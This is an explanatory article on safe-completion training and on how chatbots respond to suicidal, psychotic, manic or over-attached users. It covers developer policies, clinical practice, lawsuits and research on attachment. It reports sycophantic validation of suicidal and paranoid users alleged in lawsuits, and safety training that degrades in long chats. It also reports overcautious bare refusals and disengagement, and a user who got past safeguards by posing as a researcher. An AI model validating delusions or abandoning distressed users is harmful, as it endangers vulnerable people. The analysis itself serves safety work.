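# Safe-completion training for mental health crises and emotional reliance on chatbots

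## What a safe completion is, and why a refusal fails a person in distress

A safe completion is the most helpful reply a chatbot can give within its developer's safety policy, the written rules for which replies are acceptable in a given kind of conversation. Safe-completion training teaches a chatbot to give such replies. OpenAI introduced the method with its GPT-5 model in August 2025. It replaced refusal training, which had taught earlier models either to comply with a request in full or to refuse it. The published research on the method deals mostly with requests for dangerous or forbidden content, but OpenAI also uses it in its work on users who show signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania, or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

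Suppose a user writes late at night: "I can't do this any more. Help me write a goodbye letter to my sister so she won't blame herself." If the chatbot fully complies, it writes the letter, which gives practical help towards a suicide and hints that the plan is reasonable. A bare refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," avoids this but leaves the user as alone as before, and they may conclude that telling anyone is pointless. In a safe completion, the chatbot also doesn't write the goodbye letter, but it acknowledges how much pain the user is in, asks whether they are in danger right now, gives a crisis line number and offers to help them write a different message telling their sister how bad tonight is. This keeps the conversation open and directs the user towards another person.

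Even before 2025, ChatGPT was designed to do better than a bare refusal, at least for suicide. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company had since early 2023 trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, acknowledge the user's feelings and steer them towards help, such as the 988 crisis line in the US or Samaritans in the UK. Other kinds of distress got less attention. The same statement describes a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and enthusiastically says they can drive around the clock. OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might miss the danger, or take the remark as play and reinforce it by asking curious questions. The message contains no request, so a model that has learned only when to refuse has not learned how to respond to it.

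### What refusal training taught

A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that developers train to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency but no settled way of treating the people who write to it. Developers add that in a later phase called post-training, which usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on prompts paired with good replies, adjusting its internal numbers to make similar replies more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring system rates each one, and the adjustments make high-scoring replies more likely. There are too many replies for people to rate by hand, so the score generally comes from a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a number. The chatbot learns to do whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not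 the developers intended it. If agreeable replies get high scores, for example, the chatbot can become sycophantic, flattering users and telling them they are right.

Refusal training scored a model on whether it refused when it should. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI paper that introduced safe-completion training, argues that this made models brittle, because they learned to sort requests by apparent intent and learned much less about what makes an answer dangerous. In one example, o3, an earlier OpenAI model with refusal training, received two requests for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnic material. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that put the purpose more bluntly.

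Safe-completion training assesses the reply rather than the request. The reward is high only when the reply is both safe and helpful. A reply can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by serving the user's "underlying well-being and goals" through useful alternatives or a refusal that gives reasons. For the user who wants a goodbye letter, the offer to write something different to the sister is indirect help. A bare refusal gives neither kind of help, so it would get a low reward even though it is safe.

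The paper does not show that this works for people in distress. Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. More than half concerned illicit wrongdoing, and the other topics they list are erotic content, hate speech and private data. Safety improved mainly on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, such as many questions about chemistry or biology. There are good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to a suicidal user.

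### When the user is the person at risk

Three areas of distress are the subject of OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an update the company published that October:

- Suicide and self-harm, including indirect signs that someone may be thinking about either.
- Psychosis, in which a person loses touch with what is real, and mania, a state of abnormally high energy and confidence. This area also takes in milder signs, such as an isolated delusion.
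- Emotional reliance, which is attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

OpenAI chose psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It did not give depression a separate area because it reasoned that the work on suicide already covered depression's most acute form. The company's standard safety tests had long covered suicide and self-harm, and with the October update it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to the tests for future models.

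Answering a dual-use chemistry question mostly puts other people at risk, and the risk comes from the information in the answer. A model can handle such a question by explaining the general principle and leaving out the quantities and steps. When someone is in distress, the person in danger is usually the user. No reply should contain instructions for self-harm, but much of the danger in these conversations doesn't come from information.

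A chatbot can also do harm by agreeing with the user. In a sample conversation OpenAI published, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and begs for a way to make it stop. Suggesting countermeasures would confirm the belief. In the reply OpenAI wants, the chatbot says plainly that no aircraft can take or insert thoughts, but treats the fear as real, offers a grounding exercise and suggests talking to a clinician or a trusted friend.

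In another sample, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people, and the difficulty is finding the right tone. A warm thank-you alone might deepen the habit, while a cold answer could hurt someone who has few others to talk to. In OpenAI's preferred reply, the chatbot is friendly, explains that it is there to add to what people give the user, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. Neither user asked for anything a policy would forbid, so it is hard to say what the chatbot would be refusing.

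Danger can also build up over many messages that each look harmless. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a newer model, describes tests built on self-harm conversations of this kind. Typically, no single message reveals the user's intent, though the conversation as a whole can.

Yuan and colleagues describe a policy on illicit behaviour that covers dual-use requests. Once a user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should refuse courteously and disengage, even if the information itself is allowed. Applying this rule to a suicidal user would do real harm, because the worst time to disengage is when the user has clearly stated their intent. Developers who want safe completions for people in distress therefore need different rules as well as a different reward.

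### The August 2025 admission and the lawsuits

Yuan and colleagues' paper is dated 11 August 2025. On 26 August, in the statement that described the sleepless driver, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It said ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that went against the safeguards. OpenAI also said that its classifiers, separate programs that screen content, had sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were and let through material they should have blocked.

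That same month Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to Courthouse News, they allege that ChatGPT went from homework assistant to "suicide coach" over several months. Their seven claims include wrongful death, negligence, product liability and failure to warn. The parents say the chatbot gave instructions. They also object to how it agreed with Adam, and say it was working as designed, "to continually encourage and validate whatever Adam expressed".

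Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI has denied responsibility in a wrongful death suit over a US teenager and said that ChatGPT encouraged the user to seek help. That defence does not necessarily contradict the families' accounts, because if safeguards weaken as a conversation grows, a chatbot can recommend help many times and still fail later.

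More suits followed in November 2025, when two legal groups filed on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported their claim that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. People other than the user can also be in danger. In December the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman from Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Police say her son killed her and then himself. According to Fortune (2025), the heirs allege that ChatGPT had validated his paranoid delusions about her.

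At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the California cases coordinated into a single proceeding, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted 12. The motion for coordination discussed eight of them. Five of these were wrongful death claims over people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law, one of the groups behind the suits, traces the coordinated cases to GPT-4o in its *Case Update*. OpenAI released that model before it adopted safe-completion training, so these early cases provide little evidence about whether the newer method works.

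By 1 December 2026 the proceeding before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model. His family allege that the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, his father recalls that "eudaimonia", a term from Greek ethics, and its translation "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If the family's account is right, much of the harm came from tone and repetition, which a filter for dangerous instructions would probably miss.

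The Habib family also object that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after the boy disclosed suicidal thoughts. This seems to conflict with the case against refusals, since a safe completion keeps the conversation going. But unlike a bare refusal, ending a chat while alerting emergency services puts the person in touch with someone.

A central legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families answer that design choices, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety, are defects in a product. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

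The state of Florida also sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The main charge in the October suits is that the company made unfounded safety claims, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states also argue that sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion served to make users dependent on the product.

### A training method and a test result

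Alongside its October 2025 update, OpenAI published an addendum to the GPT-5 system card with new tests for emotional reliance and mental health. For the main score, "not_unsafe", a grading model checked that the chatbot had produced nothing the relevant policy disallows. The main score in the GPT-6 Astra card of 3 September 2026 is the "safe completion rate", which has almost the same definition but covers the model's actions as well as its replies. OpenAI measures it without system-level safeguards, the protections outside the model's own reply, so the figure describes the model alone and not ChatGPT as people use it.

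"Safe completion" therefore has two meanings. In the 2025 paper, it means a kind of reply that is helpful by definition, and also the training that produces such replies. In the 2026 system card, it is a test result, and a reply passes if it breaks no rule. Other researchers use the term differently. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, presents a technique that doesn't change which requests the model refuses but makes its replies to those requests more explanatory and constructive.

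If the user who wanted a goodbye letter received only a polite refusal, that would be a poor safe completion in the 2025 sense. In the 2026 sense it would pass, unless the self-harm policy specifically rules out such replies. OpenAI acknowledged the general problem in *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, its plain-language account of the method, writing that "a model can be safe if it refuses everything". In the Astra card, it therefore plots how well a model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones, to catch a model that scores well on safety by refusing, hedging or lecturing people it should have helped.

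## Writing the rules for suicide, self-harm, psychosis and mania

Before developers can train a model to respond well to someone in distress, they need a written definition of a good reply. "Be empathetic" is too vague, because a chatbot that agrees that aircraft are stealing the user's thoughts could pass as empathetic. The rules must be specific enough that different graders will usually reach the same verdict on a reply. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, because the work takes both subject knowledge and AI expertise. Without clear rules, some risks go uncovered, enforcement varies and filters block too much.

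### OpenAI's five steps

OpenAI described its process in October 2025. It first defines the problem by mapping the kinds of harm that could occur. With delusions, for instance, a chatbot might confirm a false belief or humiliate the person for holding it. The company then uses tests, data from real conversations and user research to measure where and how the risks arise. Next, outside mental health and safety experts review the definitions and policies. OpenAI then reduces the risks by post-training the model and changing the product. Finally, it measures again and revises any changes that didn't work.

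OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to each kind of sensitive conversation. Each taxonomy describes the conversation's features and the model's ideal and undesired behaviour. The company uses these guides to teach the model and to track its performance before and after release. This keeps training and testing consistent, but a mistake in a taxonomy would affect both. If OpenAI wrongly classed a cold reply as ideal, the model would learn to write such replies and then score well for them.

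A lot therefore depends on the outside experts. More than 170 clinicians from OpenAI's network of nearly 300 helped with the October work. Some wrote ideal replies, while others rated the models' replies or advised on the general approach. Clinicians don't always agree on which reply is best. OpenAI describes the taxonomies only briefly in public, and its more detailed public rules on distress are in a different document.

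### The Model Spec on distress

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public rulebook for how the company's models should behave. The 27 October 2025 edition has two main sections on distress. The first forbids the model to encourage self-harm, delusions or mania. It is a root-level rule, so neither users nor the businesses that build products on the model can switch it off. The second, on supporting users in mental health discussions, is a default that both groups can adjust.

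Under the root-level rule, the model should withhold dangerous information and also convey that the user isn't alone and that people can help. If the danger is imminent, it should always advise seeking help immediately. The same applies when the context strongly suggests a risk to the user's life, even if they never mention suicide, as in one of OpenAI's examples, "Maybe everyone would be better off if I just went away for good".

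The second section covers how the model should reply. The model should acknowledge the user's feelings, help them feel heard and gently encourage them to seek more support. It should avoid judging them, diagnosing them, recommending particular treatments, giving unrealistic reassurance or pretending to know what they are going through. It should also "never change or quit the conversation". Yuan and colleagues described the opposite rule for illicit behaviour, under which the model disengages once a user states a harmful intent. But the rule against quitting is in the adjustable section, so a business building on the model could apparently override it and tell the model to end the conversation.

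These principles would be hard to grade without the sample replies that come with them, which OpenAI labels as compliant, as having minor issues or as violations. In one example, a user in the US says they have let everyone down again and might kill themselves. In the compliant reply, the chatbot acknowledges how painful that is, suggests reaching out to someone they trust and gives crisis numbers. OpenAI lists three violations:

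- The chatbot says that it isn't a therapist, encourages the user to find one and gives a helpline number.
- It tells the user that there are many great things to live for and that they should stay positive.
- It says it isn't comfortable with the topic and suggests another.

The first of these gives accurate information and a real referral, but it presumably fails because the chatbot doesn't respond to anything the person said.

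### How clinicians judge severity

In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) compare the labs' published rules with clinical practice. They prepared the review for a March 2026 workshop run by the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with members from industry, universities and civil society. OpenAI hosted the workshop at its New York offices.

Clinicians commonly use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale to structure their assessments and describe the seriousness of the risk in shared terms. The scale ranges from passive thoughts (a wish to be dead without any intention of acting on it) through active thoughts of suicide, planning, intent and preparation to an attempt.

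Crisis hotlines often use a simpler framework called QPR, for "question, persuade, refer", which members of the public can also learn. The responder asks directly whether the person is thinking of hurting themselves and whether they have a plan, then persuades them to accept help and directs them to it. A clinician may also draw up a safety plan with someone at risk, which Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish from telling them to call 988. The plan is a written list of warning signs, coping strategies, people to turn to and emergency contacts, along with steps to make the means of suicide harder to reach.

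The Model Spec doesn't set out a different reply for each level of severity, apart from the extra duty when danger is imminent. Combining its rules with these clinical practices gives roughly the following scheme:

| Level | What the person expresses | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Passive thoughts | A wish to be dead, with no intention of acting | Acknowledge the pain, ask directly about suicide and encourage them to talk to someone they trust |
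| Active thoughts | Thoughts of ending their life | Ask whether they have a plan, give a crisis line and talk about what and who has helped before |
| Plan | A decision about how or when | Do all of this, and encourage them to get another person's help in putting the means out of reach |
| Intent or preparation | A decision to act, or first steps towards it | Urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line now, and help them bring in another person |

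At every level, the chatbot should withhold information about means and stay in the conversation.

The levels don't reliably predict what will happen next. People can move towards crisis and back within a single conversation, and some people whom clinicians label low-risk soon act on thoughts they never mentioned. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. The strongest predictors are past self-harm and suicide attempts, and most AI systems have no access to that history. It would therefore be a mistake to reserve direct questions and real support for users who seem to be at the highest level.

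### Where the labs' rules differ from clinical practice

None of the sample replies to suicidal users printed in OpenAI's Model Spec includes a direct question about suicide. In one example, a user has lost their job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy an everyday item that could be used for self-harm. In the compliant reply, the chatbot expresses concern and tells them to contact a professional or a helpline if they feel they might harm themselves, while in the violation it sympathises and then answers the question. Someone trained in QPR would ask whether the user was thinking of suicide. This would give the user an opening to talk, or to explain if they had an ordinary reason for buying the item.

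In the Model Spec's rules on illicit behaviour, OpenAI forbids the model to ask about a user's intent to decide whether to comply. The rule makes some sense there, since a user with bad intentions can lie. A suicidal user can lie too, but asking about intent is still worthwhile because it shows the user that they can talk about suicide.

The labs also handle referrals differently from clinicians, who may use a "warm handoff", personally connecting the patient to the next provider. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals. As far as they knew, no AI company was connecting suicidal users directly to human support or reporting them to law enforcement. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. There is a clinical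 argument for this restraint, since some people avoid helplines because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. But it leaves the chatbot with little to offer beyond a phone number and more conversation. OpenAI has said it is considering a network of licensed professionals that people could reach through ChatGPT.

The companies disagree about whether the chatbot should keep talking. According to Saltz and Leibowicz's comparison of public policies as of February 2026, Google's Gemini shows crisis resources and doesn't continue the conversation when a prompt is very likely to be about suicide or self-harm. This avoids saying anything harmful, but by clinical standards it may amount to abandoning the person. Meta's published rules are mostly for developers who build on its Llama models. Developers can use the suicide and self-harm category in its Llama Guard filter to block replies that encourage,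 enable or endorse it, but the rules offer little guidance on what to say instead. xAI prohibits Grok from promoting or facilitating self-harm, while DeepSeek's terms of use did not mention the subject.

Models may fail to stay in the conversation even when they are supposed to. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 study by Santos and colleagues in which four licensed mental health professionals defined five behaviours for a crisis reply: acknowledging the risk, expressing concern, encouraging the user to seek help, naming specific resources and inviting the user to keep talking. Few of the six models tested consistently gave practical support or kept the conversation open. Judd and colleagues tested OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model, for the same five behaviours and found that it became less likely to invite further conversation as the signs of suicide risk grew.

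### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic's rules for its Claude chatbot are closer to OpenAI's than to Google's. Under the company's published protocol for suicide and self-harm, Claude should respond with empathy, remain supportive, refer users to trained people and encourage them to contact those they trust. The company bases this on crisis intervention research, according to which reducing isolation, helping people regulate their emotions and making sure they feel heard are critical to stabilising them. The protocol also covers users who want advice on helping someone else, a case that rules about the user's own safety can easily miss.

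In a December 2025 post on user well-being, Anthropic said it had begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. The association is bringing together clinicians, researchers and people who have coped with suicidal thoughts to advise on how Claude should handle these conversations. Anthropic plans to use their guidance in training, product design and testing. The post also says that in tests of longer conversations, Anthropic checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions, offers resources without being overbearing, and avoids both refusing too much and sharing too much.

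Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants the model to have, relies more on judgement than the Model Spec does. Claude should weigh the user's well-being against other values, including their right to make choices that may harm them. The constitution's example is a legal but very dangerous activity, where Claude can express concern but should respect the user's decision. On its own, that principle could lead to a terrible reply to a suicidal user, so the separate protocol is important. Relying on judgement can help with situations nobody foresaw, but it gives a grader less to check a reply against. Anthropic also says it may use some of its more specific guidelines mainly in training, without publishing them widely, so outsiders can't fully compare its rules with OpenAI's.

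### Taking the fear seriously without confirming the belief

Under OpenAI's root-level rule for psychosis and mania, the model should affirm what the user feels without affirming or escalating an unfounded belief that might lead to distress. Two examples in the Model Spec show that the right reply also depends on the user's state.

In the first example, a user says that television newscasters can read their thoughts but shows no sign of distress. The compliant reply says that minds can find meaningful patterns in coincidences, and asks whether the newscasters have ever said nothing related to the user's thoughts. In the second, the user says the newscasters are speaking directly to them and that this is starting to stress them out, and asks why they might be a target. OpenAI grades the same exploratory reply as having minor issues here because it doesn't respond to the signs of distress,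 so a grader has to read the user's message as well as the reply. In the compliant version, the chatbot says it can't explain why newscasters would single the user out, adds that some people have such experiences under stress, and suggests talking to a clinician or someone they trust.

OpenAI's longer example, about the aircraft and the stolen thoughts, is set late in a long conversation. The preferred reply begins by thanking the user and says that they are clearly scared and under a lot of stress. That is true whether or not aircraft are overhead, so the chatbot can say it without reservation.

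The chatbot then contradicts the user on one point: "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It doesn't deny that they saw something, and it allows that what they are noticing may still feel unexplained. This is sensible because the chatbot can't know what flew over the house, but it can be sure that nothing flying overhead was reading the user's mind, which is the most frightening part of the belief. It also says that people can feel targeted when they are anxious or overwhelmed, which gives the user another way to understand the experience without a diagnosis.

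Next, the chatbot answers the request for help by suggesting that the user breathe slowly, put their feet firmly on the floor, and name things they can see, touch and hear. These steps are meant to ease the panic and draw attention back to the room. The chatbot then asks whether the user would feel okay talking to a professional, a friend or a doctor, and mentions the 988 line. It ends by asking what feels most frightening right now, which keeps the conversation going and steers it towards the fear.

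The reply is long for someone who is panicking. The chatbot tells the user they are "paying very close attention", which a person with paranoid beliefs could take as praise for their vigilance. It also doesn't ask whether the user might hurt themselves or someone else, although the lawsuit over Suzanne Adams's death alleges that a chatbot's validation of paranoid beliefs ended in violence. Its flat denial goes further than either of the Model Spec's compliant replies about the newscasters. Directness may suit a terrified user better than gentle questions, but someone with a fixed belief might stop listening.

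Anthropic ran into a related problem when it trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more. The training helped the model change course in conversations that might have become sycophantic, but in testing the pushback could feel excessive to users. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to explain what a tarot card means without debating whether tarot works, because both sides understand that the answer is given within the practice. Someone who sincerely believes newscasters are targeting them and asks why has no such understanding with the chatbot, so answering on their terms would confirm the delusion.

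With mania, the risk often comes from an ordinary request. In the Model Spec's example, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flights to Iceland for the next day. In the reply that follows the Spec, the chatbot acknowledges their energy, points out how little they have slept and that the decision may be impulsive, and suggests rest and a talk with a professional or a loved one. It doesn't look up the flights or say that it is leaving them out. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be open about not helping, even if it doesn't give its reasons. Being open seems better here too, since a user who thinks the chatbot has misunderstood will probably ask again.

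### Hard cases

**Fiction and research.** A novelist may need to write about suicide and a student may need to study it, but someone in danger can pose as either. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an autobiographical essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who got round a chatbot's safeguards while suicidal by denying suicidal thoughts and claiming to be a student doing research. Anthropic treats suicide prevention research as benign, but in its tests it classes fiction, other research questions and indirect expressions of distress as ambiguous. Safe completion helps here because the chatbot doesn't have to work out who is telling the truth. It can help with a character's state of mind, the family's grief or the findings of prevention research, and leave out details of method for everyone. It can still miss someone who presents their own crisis as a character's, so it also needs to notice when the story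 starts to sound like the user's own life.

A bereaved person may want comfort that isn't true. In Anthropic's example, someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done. It can say that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and that the person's grief shows how much they cared. OpenAI's sample replies may not meet the same standard. They assure suicidal users that there are people who care deeply about them, which the chatbot doesn't know and a very isolated user may have good reason to doubt. Saying that trained counsellors are available to listen would be easier to defend.

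**Indirect hints.** Saltz and Leibowicz describe a theory that the desire for suicide can arise when people feel both that they are a burden and that they don't belong. The Model Spec's line about everyone being better off clearly expresses the first feeling. Other hints only make sense together. OpenAI said in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that it had updated its policies and training so that earlier signs of distress change how the model treats a later request that looks ordinary. A separate model also writes short notes about earlier safety concerns, which ChatGPT can use in other conversations. Mental health experts advised on when to create these notes and how long ChatGPT should use them. The update covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it may not cover the user who has stopped sleeping and feels invincible.

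**Chronic self-harm.** Many people who injure themselves do so to relieve emotional pain and don't want to die. If a chatbot gives them a crisis line number in every reply, they may feel that it hasn't understood them. In dialectical behaviour therapy, one of the best-supported treatments, clinicians recognise what the self-harm does for the person and teach them other ways to cope, such as paced breathing, intense exercise and muscle relaxation. They reserve more intensive safety planning for suicidal thoughts. But self-harm is also one of the strongest predictors of later suicide risk, so the chatbot can't treat it as minor.

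The Model Spec covers suicide and non-suicidal self-injury under a single rule on self-harm. Saltz and Leibowicz think detailed guidance should treat them separately, though they discuss the two together because AI systems have difficulty determining a user's precise intent. The Model Spec also tells the model to avoid normalising harmful behaviour or recommending specific treatments, so a cautious grader might mark down some of what a therapist would say.

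### Stricter rules for under-18s

OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec in December 2025. According to *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), ChatGPT should put a teenager's safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals. It should also encourage offline relationships, be clear about what teenagers can expect, and avoid condescending to them or treating them as adults. It should take extra care with suicide, self-harm, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. When the risk is imminent, it should urge the teenager to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

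The rules on fiction are also stricter. When OpenAI announced its plans for teenagers, Particle.news' *OpenAI Unveils Teen-Specific ChatGPT With Age Checks and Crisis Protocols* reported that ChatGPT would refuse to discuss self-harm with them even in creative contexts. This closes the route that Ellenhorn used. A flat refusal, though, would recreate the old problem for a teenager who can only talk about their own feelings through a story. The December principles allow a better reply, since they call for safer alternatives and encouragement to seek trusted support.

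In August 2026 OpenAI put these protections into a separate version of the product. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users are automatically moved to this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. Parents who have linked their accounts can receive notifications in limited high-risk situations, and OpenAI is adding notifications about eating disorders. An updated set of under-18 rules also forbids ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence. These measures all depend on identifying the user's age correctly, and TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that OpenAI accepts its automated systems can make mistakes. When it announced the principles, OpenAI said it would default to the teenage experience if it wasn't confident about someone's age.

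Anthropic avoids writing separate rules for teenagers by requiring users of Claude.ai to be at least 18. Users confirm their age when they sign up, and Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. A 16-year-old who gets past these checks uses a model whose rules are written for adults. Smaller developers often have to write their own rules for teenagers from scratch. In March 2026 OpenAI released six ready-made teen safety policies for them, covering subjects such as graphic violence, dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, but not suicide or self-harm.

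### Legal duties

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations, and it exempts tools such as customer-service bots. Operators must maintain a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing suicide and self-harm content and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must publish the details on their websites. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the user is talking to an AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including the number of crisis referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue.

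Anthropic's published protocol includes much of what the law requires, such as named crisis services and a commitment to evidence-based methods. But the legal standard for the reply itself is low. A disclaimer followed by a helpline number would probably satisfy the duty to refer, even though OpenAI grades that reply as a violation. A cautious company might also read the duty to prevent "suicide content" as a reason to end the conversation.

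## Deciding when attachment to a chatbot becomes a harm

Suppose two people each tell a chatbot at midnight, "You're the only one I can talk to right now." One is a nurse on a night shift whose friends are asleep. The other has stopped answering her friends' messages because she finds the chatbot easier to talk to. A warm reply comforts the nurse, but it might make it easier for the second woman to keep ignoring her friends.

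Emotional reliance is therefore the hardest of OpenAI's three areas to write rules for. Neither woman has asked for anything dangerous, and one warm reply does little harm. Any harm builds up over months of similar conversations, and a grader who sees only one message and one reply can't tell the two users apart.

### Healthy engagement and exclusive attachment

OpenAI distinguishes healthy engagement from "concerning patterns of use", such as an exclusive attachment that harms the user's relationships or well-being or interferes with their obligations. By this definition, neither affection for a chatbot nor talking to it every day is a problem in itself. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment.

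Conversations with a chatbot rarely show the harm that attachment to it does to the rest of a user's life. Users may mention a missed shift or a cancelled dinner, but many won't. Even when they do, it may be unclear whether they lost friends because of the chatbot or turned to it after losing them.

In a milder case, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. In OpenAI's sample reply, the chatbot says it is glad the user enjoys their conversations, but it doesn't agree that AIs are better company or say that it prefers this user to others or would miss them. It says real people can surprise the user, challenge them and show care in ways that go beyond words on a screen, then asks what makes talking to it feel easier or better.

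The question is the most useful part of the reply because different answers call for different help. One user might say that people mock their stammer, another that their husband has died and their friends have stopped calling. But the chatbot asks only after it has argued for human company, and a user who has been badly treated by people may hear that argument as a rebuttal. It also says "I can be here anytime", which promotes a constant availability that no friend can match.

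The user has expressed a preference, which doesn't meet OpenAI's definition of reliance. The chatbot doesn't ask anything that would establish whether the user is reliant on it, such as whether they have seen anyone this week. The reply seems reasonable as a single gentle nudge. If the chatbot replied this way every time someone expressed affection, it would become tiresome, and some users would feel rejected.

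### Does chatbot use cause dependence or loneliness?

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two linked studies. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), used automatic classifiers to analyze more than 3 million conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. It compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had ranked among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Most people in the sample used ChatGPT in neutral or practical ways, and a small group produced a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, even among the power users.

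Very heavy use correlated with signs of dependence, but this doesn't show which came first. Lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more.

In the second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week randomized trial with 981 people. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

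People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. This result attracted much of the attention, but it is also a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign the amount of use. Participants averaged a little over five minutes a day, so the trial reveals little about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial also couldn't show whether they would have been better off without one.

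A later experiment provides stronger evidence about cause. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how much a chatbot's behavior was aimed at forming a relationship with the user. They made five versions of one open model, Llama-3.1-70B, using a steering vector, a pattern added to or subtracted from a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had life experiences. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

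The warmer versions produced more attachment than the colder ones. On 100-point scales, sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher, the feeling of being understood was 10 points higher, and the intention to seek AI companionship was almost 6 points higher. Reliance, which included wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on its advice, was about 3 points higher. Emotional health did not differ, and social health differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

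The warmer versions also became less appealing over time. Participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Meanwhile, sadness at parting grew. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between liking something and wanting it, a pattern known from addiction research. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would lead one more person to develop this pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, the figure was one in 11.

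The experiment shows that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment, at least in the general population. It doesn't show that the attachment made people unhappier, and the "dependency" profile is far from a clinical diagnosis. People assigned to emotional topics did end the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those assigned to politics, but possibly because the political conversations helped. Compared with 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once, the political group was doing better and the emotional group about the same, though this comparison was not randomized.

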